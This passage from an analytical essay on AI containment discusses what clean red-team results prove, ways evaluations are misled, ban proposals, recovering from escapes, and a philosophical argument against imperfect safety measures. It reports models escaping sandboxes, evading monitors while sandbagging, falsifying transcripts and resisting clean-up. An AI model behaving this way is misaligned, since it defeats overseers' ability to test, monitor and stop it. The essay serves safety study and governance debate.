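These scores are evidence of the attackers' skill, and they suggest that a perimeter tested against this year's models could be out of date within months. They do not show how often a well-built sandbox fails, because the researchers deliberately put a known flaw into each container. But during the benchmark's development, models also got out by four unintended routes, which the researchers had to close.

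### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose that red teams make 1,000 serious attempts on a perimeter and none succeeds. The breach rate could still be above zero. If p is the breach rate, the formula for repeated, independent attempts puts the chance of a clean record at (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. At any higher rate, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this. A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.

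Even at a rate as low as 0.3%, 1,000 further attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one breach. This is because the testers set the bound at the rate that would give 1,000 attempts only a 5% chance of passing without a breach, and the next 1,000 would have the same chance.

The bound is the highest breach rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, not the most likely one. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now put the chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50% (1 − 1001/2001). Engineers who had proved the sandbox correct could reasonably start out more optimistic and would end up with a lower figure.

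To be 95% confident that the chance of an escape over the next 1,000 attempts was below 1%, testers would need about 298,000 tests without an escape, or roughly 300 for each of those attempts. Automated testing makes that many tests possible, and Anthropic's first search of its records covered almost half as many runs. Strictly speaking, though, the count should restart after every repair or update, because the earlier tests were of a different perimeter.

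Small numbers of tests prove much less. Marchand and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each task. A model that failed all five could still have a success rate of up to 45% on that task, at the same 95% confidence, so a score of zero does not show that the model cannot do the task.

More tests cannot justify the assumption that later attempts will resemble the earlier ones. If a thousand people who cannot pick locks fail to open a door, we learn almost nothing about whether a locksmith could open it, and testing a million such people would not help. The 0.3% bound applies only to attackers like those in the tests, so it puts no limit on how often a superintelligence would succeed.

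### When tests and records mislead

These calculations also assume that test results show how a model will behave outside the test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Evaluators already have to deal with models recognising tests, as Anthropic did in its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

If a model recognises nine tests in ten and never tries to leave during those, 1,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 100 unrecognised ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, a clean record gives no bound. A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may take risks in what it believes is a game. Evaluators who know that a model recognised a test may therefore not know whether to adjust the result up or down.

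The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's model Astra took unauthorised action against targets in 0% of cases in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, while another model did so in about 48%. The difference probably reflects a real improvement. But zero unauthorised actions in 100 trials, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%. A model that had read about the incident might also recognise a test based on it.

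Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, creates a different error. The Rundown AI also reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past its monitors and concealed that it was underperforming on purpose. Most of these tests told the model to evade oversight, so they are good evidence of its abilities but weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the week's news that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, where evaluators particularly need a model's full effort.

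Designers who underestimated a model would probably give it too weak a perimeter. The error would be worse if the same model also tested that perimeter, because if it held back, its report would look the same as if it had tried and found no flaws. Such self-testing could become common, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding its abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model behind the breach because it had underestimated its abilities. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," which is sensible advice but difficult to turn into a specification.

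The records of a test may also be false. After the Hugging Face incident, METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Testers who rely on such records may count a breach as a clean run. If the records reveal only half of all breaches, 1,000 apparently clean tests put the upper bound on the breach rate at about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. The greater concern is that the missing breaches may not be a random half, because a system that escaped and wanted to hide it would have the most reason to falsify the record of that run.

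The permanent records that OpenAI wants would prevent anyone from altering a log, but they would not help if the agent had written a false account to begin with.

### Narrowing the gap

Engineers can reduce all three problems by relying less on what the model writes about itself. Equipment outside the sandbox can record network traffic whether or not the model mentions it. OpenAI now first runs detectors on a model's internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which also examine the model's tool use. These investigators are AI systems too, so they may share some of the monitored model's blind spots, and operators should not treat them as a fully independent layer.

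Outside assessors can also help. OpenAI has let some of them read its models' written reasoning, and says this allowed them to identify cases of sandbagging they might otherwise have missed. Others tested models with and without safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most capable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. A public body has less reason than a developer to hope for a clean result. To assess containment, though, its testing would have to start well before release, since the perimeter matters most while the model is still inside the company.

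Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI found that Astra was better aligned than its model Sol but that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. The incidents of 2026 only partly support this. OpenAI noticed the September breach far sooner than the first one, though the agents made no great effort to hide.

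Another remedy is to give a red team advantages that a contained AI should not have, such as the building plans, the source code and the help of an employee. If the team still fails, the perimeter has some margin against attackers of similar skill. Nobody knows how to estimate from this the margin against a more intelligent attacker. A superintelligence might work out for itself some of what the red team had to be told.

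Testers can plant flaws and measure how many the red team finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, it probably finds about 90% of flaws of that kind. If it misses many easy ones, it is either weak or holding back, so a report that it found no flaws is weak evidence that there are none. Benchmarks like the one by Marchand and colleagues can provide a similar check, because every task has a known solution. A deceptive model could still report the planted flaws and omit the others, if it could tell them apart.

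Results from weaker attackers might also show a trend. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing budget. Developers could use such a trend to predict how well the next model would do, then compare the prediction with the result. A long run of accurate predictions would be a good reason to trust the next one, but a much weaker reason to trust a prediction about a superintelligence, which might be far outside the range they had measured.

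A careful safety case could therefore set a rated limit for the perimeter, as engineers do for a lift or a bridge. It would cover models up to a stated level of ability and lapse as soon as a model became more capable than the attackers who had tested the perimeter. Operators would need to measure each new model's ability accurately, and a model could spoil that measurement by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A superintelligence would be over the limit from the start, so the test results would not apply to it, although the proofs and the absence of network cables still would.

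## Is an imperfect perimeter still worth building?

Engineers cannot certify any perimeter for a superintelligence, but people build many barriers that they expect to fail eventually. A fire door that lasts an hour is worth having because people can leave the building in that time. Similarly, the value of a containment facility depends on what its operators would do before it failed, and the main positions differ mostly on what that would be.

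### Building nothing that needs a perimeter

Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, even in a secure facility, because building one with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have described how governments could prevent it from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on far smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power.

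The agreement would ban training new models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so some models already in public use exceed it. People could keep using those. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

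A limit on computing power would not work for long on its own, because better methods reduce the computing power developers need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The agreement therefore also bans the research behind such improvements, though its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

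Such an agreement is also an imperfect perimeter, since a country could leave it or hide a project from inspectors. But the people trying to evade it would be no cleverer than the people enforcing it, which is a large advantage over trying to contain a superintelligence.

The drafters admit that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Their reply compares the agreement with an unrestrained race, not with milder regulation. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

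In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour support a worldwide ban on superintelligence but oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. Companies could respond to a US-only ban by improving their algorithms or moving abroad. The rules Leahy and Alfour want would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so that no country had to stop first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

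Even a successful ban would leave some need for containment. A halt to training would not remove existing models like those that broke into Hugging Face. The drafters also suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has succeeded consistently for several years and a globally monitored project can proceed cautiously. The people running that project would presumably want the best perimeter anyone could build.

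### What a temporary perimeter can buy

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats limits on what a system can do as a temporary measure at best, because people who want to use the system freely must eventually get its goals right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave containment a similar role in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner hoped that AI systems would do much of the research on alignment, and wanted several layers of defence, including air-gapped computers, in case alignment failed in the meantime. On this view, a perimeter only has to hold until researchers no longer need it.

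The most obvious benefit of an imperfect perimeter is time, but waiting has risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides the danger of losing control into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Delay gives safety researchers longer to reduce the step hazard, but it also adds months of state hazard.

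A perimeter can make waiting the better choice by making it safer. Suppose that training the next model now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that six months spent studying the present model would cut this to 5%. The total risk of waiting is about 8% if the present model adds 0.5% a month while researchers study it, but about 16% if it adds 2% a month. Waiting is safer only if the present model adds less than about 0.9% a month. A leaky perimeter could therefore be well worth building if it cut the monthly risk from 2% to 0.5%.

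These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges. The benefit also depends on what laboratories do with the time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that safety research can continue while work on new capabilities stops. A laboratory that kept training stronger models outside the facility would gain much less from holding one inside it.

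A perimeter can also provide a warning. If a model tries to get out while it is still weak enough to stop, its developers learn something they might not have learned from its answers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses an approach to AI safety in which evaluators track how far capabilities have outrun safety methods, and developers hold back when the gap becomes dangerous. Warnings lose much of their value if developers can't or won't hold back. Racing also leaves less time to act on them, because if new models arrive twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work.

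A perimeter has a better chance of holding the last model before a superintelligence than the superintelligence itself. An escape attempt by that earlier model would be the most valuable warning, and its developers could respond by not building the next one. However, a model clever enough to wait for a good opportunity might give them no warning.

The other benefit is the useful work a system can do while it is contained. If it proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts the proof, the theorem remains true even if the system later escapes. Operators could therefore start with questions whose answers people can check, and shut the system down once they had enough answers. Alignment research, the work Aschenbrenner's plan needs most, is harder to check.

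Scher and colleagues doubt that such a plan would succeed, because the first systems able to do the research may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Developers would also need good reason to believe that the systems were aligned, or that people could get honest work out of them even if they weren't. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Someone who agrees but expects companies to go ahead anyway still has a reason to want the perimeter.

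### Could anyone reverse an escape?

A failed perimeter would matter less if people could recover from an escape. An escaped system would have to get computing power, keep running, and avoid an effective response. Preventing any one of these would end the escape.

In 2024, METR studied "rogue replication", in which AI agents that nobody controls spread copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, although it was considering systems more capable than those that existed then. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate abilities that replication would require. The best models passed many of the tests, but the institute did not yet consider these models a credible threat.

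The incidents of 2026 do not settle the question. OpenAI's agents quickly got back online after a clean-up, but they still depended on the company's own computers, so their return does not show that a model could keep itself running after its operators turned against it.

Recovery would be much harder if the weights got out. Responders would have to find every copy, because the system could survive with just one. If they had a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, and each search was independent, they would find them all only about 37% of the time. But each copy would need suitable hardware to run, so the chip register that Scher and colleagues want would help authorities look for an escaped system as well as enforce a ban.

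A fast response would matter too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that leaked AI systems can keep becoming more capable, so people who could stop a system in the first week might be unable to a year later. Responders would also need to know where the system had been. In mid-September, Kapoor and Narayanan described newly reported activity by OpenAI agents running on a family of models that the company had shut down in July. The activity included messages on an old wiki and an attack on a software repository.

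Some people think there is little time to improve these defences. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. Amodei's warning is a forecast and came with a call to pace AI development. Planners could still prepare for the possibility cheaply by making sure they could organise a response without the internet.

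Other AI systems might help respond to an escape. In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones, but they see reasons for doubt. Aligned systems might be less capable, and misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even if other AIs opposed them. Even if an escaped system were shut down, it might already have killed people.

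### Defences outside the facility

People who expect some barriers to fail can also prepare the rest of society for those failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on restricting access to them. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they argue that society's resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central.

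This is part of a wider view of how AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani now call advanced AI transformative, but still expect people and organisations to influence the pace of change more than the technology does.

Resilience may be less neglected than claimed. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But funding does not guarantee a working defence, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

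Dependence on AI could make an escape harder to reverse. If a hospital or power company cannot work without AI, its managers may refuse to switch a dangerous system off. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a similar "point of no return", which arises because AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely. Organisations that regularly practise working without AI would find it much easier to use an off-switch.

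Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is not enough. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker. Even where defenders can eventually win, AI may be able to attack computer systems before anyone has strengthened them. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but Kapoor and colleagues do not suggest doing that. Still, their view seems better suited to AI that spreads through customers and employers than to a superintelligence deliberately working against them.

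### The doomed climber

*AI Safety*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, presents the most direct challenge to imperfect safety measures. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a more dangerous height.

Their argument against AI safety has the same form:

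1. A safety failure will occur. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The second and third premises are about averages, so the argument can still hold under some uncertainty. A climber might fall a short way onto spikes or a long way onto pillows, but higher falls could still be worse on average.

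The argument is strong if its premises hold. Suppose that the harm from a first failure doubles each year, and that a perimeter delays the failure by three years. The failure would then be eight times as bad. On average, the perimeter would reduce harm only if the delay gave developers more than a seven-in-eight chance of avoiding the failure.

The result changes if the harm has a maximum. For a climber who is already high enough to die, a fall from higher up is no worse. The philosophers accept that their argument would not apply in that case, although they think AI could do things even worse than killing everyone. If a superintelligence would cause the worst possible outcome whether it escaped this year or next, containing it for another year is a gain. The argument therefore counts more against containing weaker systems, because holding one safely might encourage developers to build the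 next.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. A reader of a forum post about the paper asked whether this premise simply assumes the conclusion. The philosophers defend it against optimists who think safety can improve faster than danger. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction does not. They add that even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

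These are good reasons to doubt that oversight can work forever, but weaker reasons to expect it to fail during a six-month test that ends with the operators shutting the system down. The paper's climbing example also considers only whether to hand over the chalk, though an onlooker could tell the climber to come down. Another forum reader objected that the example is a poor fit for the main proposal from people like Yudkowsky, which is to halt development.

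Whether the third premise applies to containment depends on how developers use the perimeter. Chalk makes climbing easier, but a strict perimeter makes development slower and more expensive. However, Cappelen and colleagues note that AI that seems safe may attract more money and so progress faster. If a company treated its perimeter as permission to build stronger models, the perimeter would act like chalk and the premise would apply.

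The second premise can be challenged because some measures also limit the damage when things go wrong. The philosophers imagine handles fixed to the mountain, which help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she falls, so using them might be a good idea overall. They class containment among the measures that limit harm, and a perimeter with a working off-switch looks more like handles than chalk. But they doubt that such measures could prevent the worst disasters, because limiting damage also depends on fallible people and is often harder than causing it.

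They also consider the reply that people might learn from a serious failure. They answer that the same argument applies to every later climb, so each new safety measure would set up a worse fall. But they admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks one bad failure would end all climbing for good. People can also learn from much smaller events. None of the 2026 breaches killed anyone, so none counts as a failure under the first premise, yet OpenAI changed its training because of them.

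In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the concern that safety measures could keep people from learning from a smaller disaster. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose that a perimeter raised the chance of successful oversight from 10% to 30%, but hid the danger so well that the chance of a ban fell from 30% to 10%. The chance of getting neither a ban nor successful oversight would be 63% with or without the perimeter, so building it would not reduce the risk.

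It is hard to say how often accidents lead to bans. *AI Survival Stories* credits the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and a small fix would not have prevented it. The 2026 breaches don't meet these conditions well, because companies could attribute them partly to configuration mistakes and fix those mistakes.

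The philosophers want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, though they do not recommend causing or allowing one. They think a near-accident might be enough. Operators who stop an attempted escape can warn the public without a disaster by publishing what the system tried to do and letting outsiders check the records.
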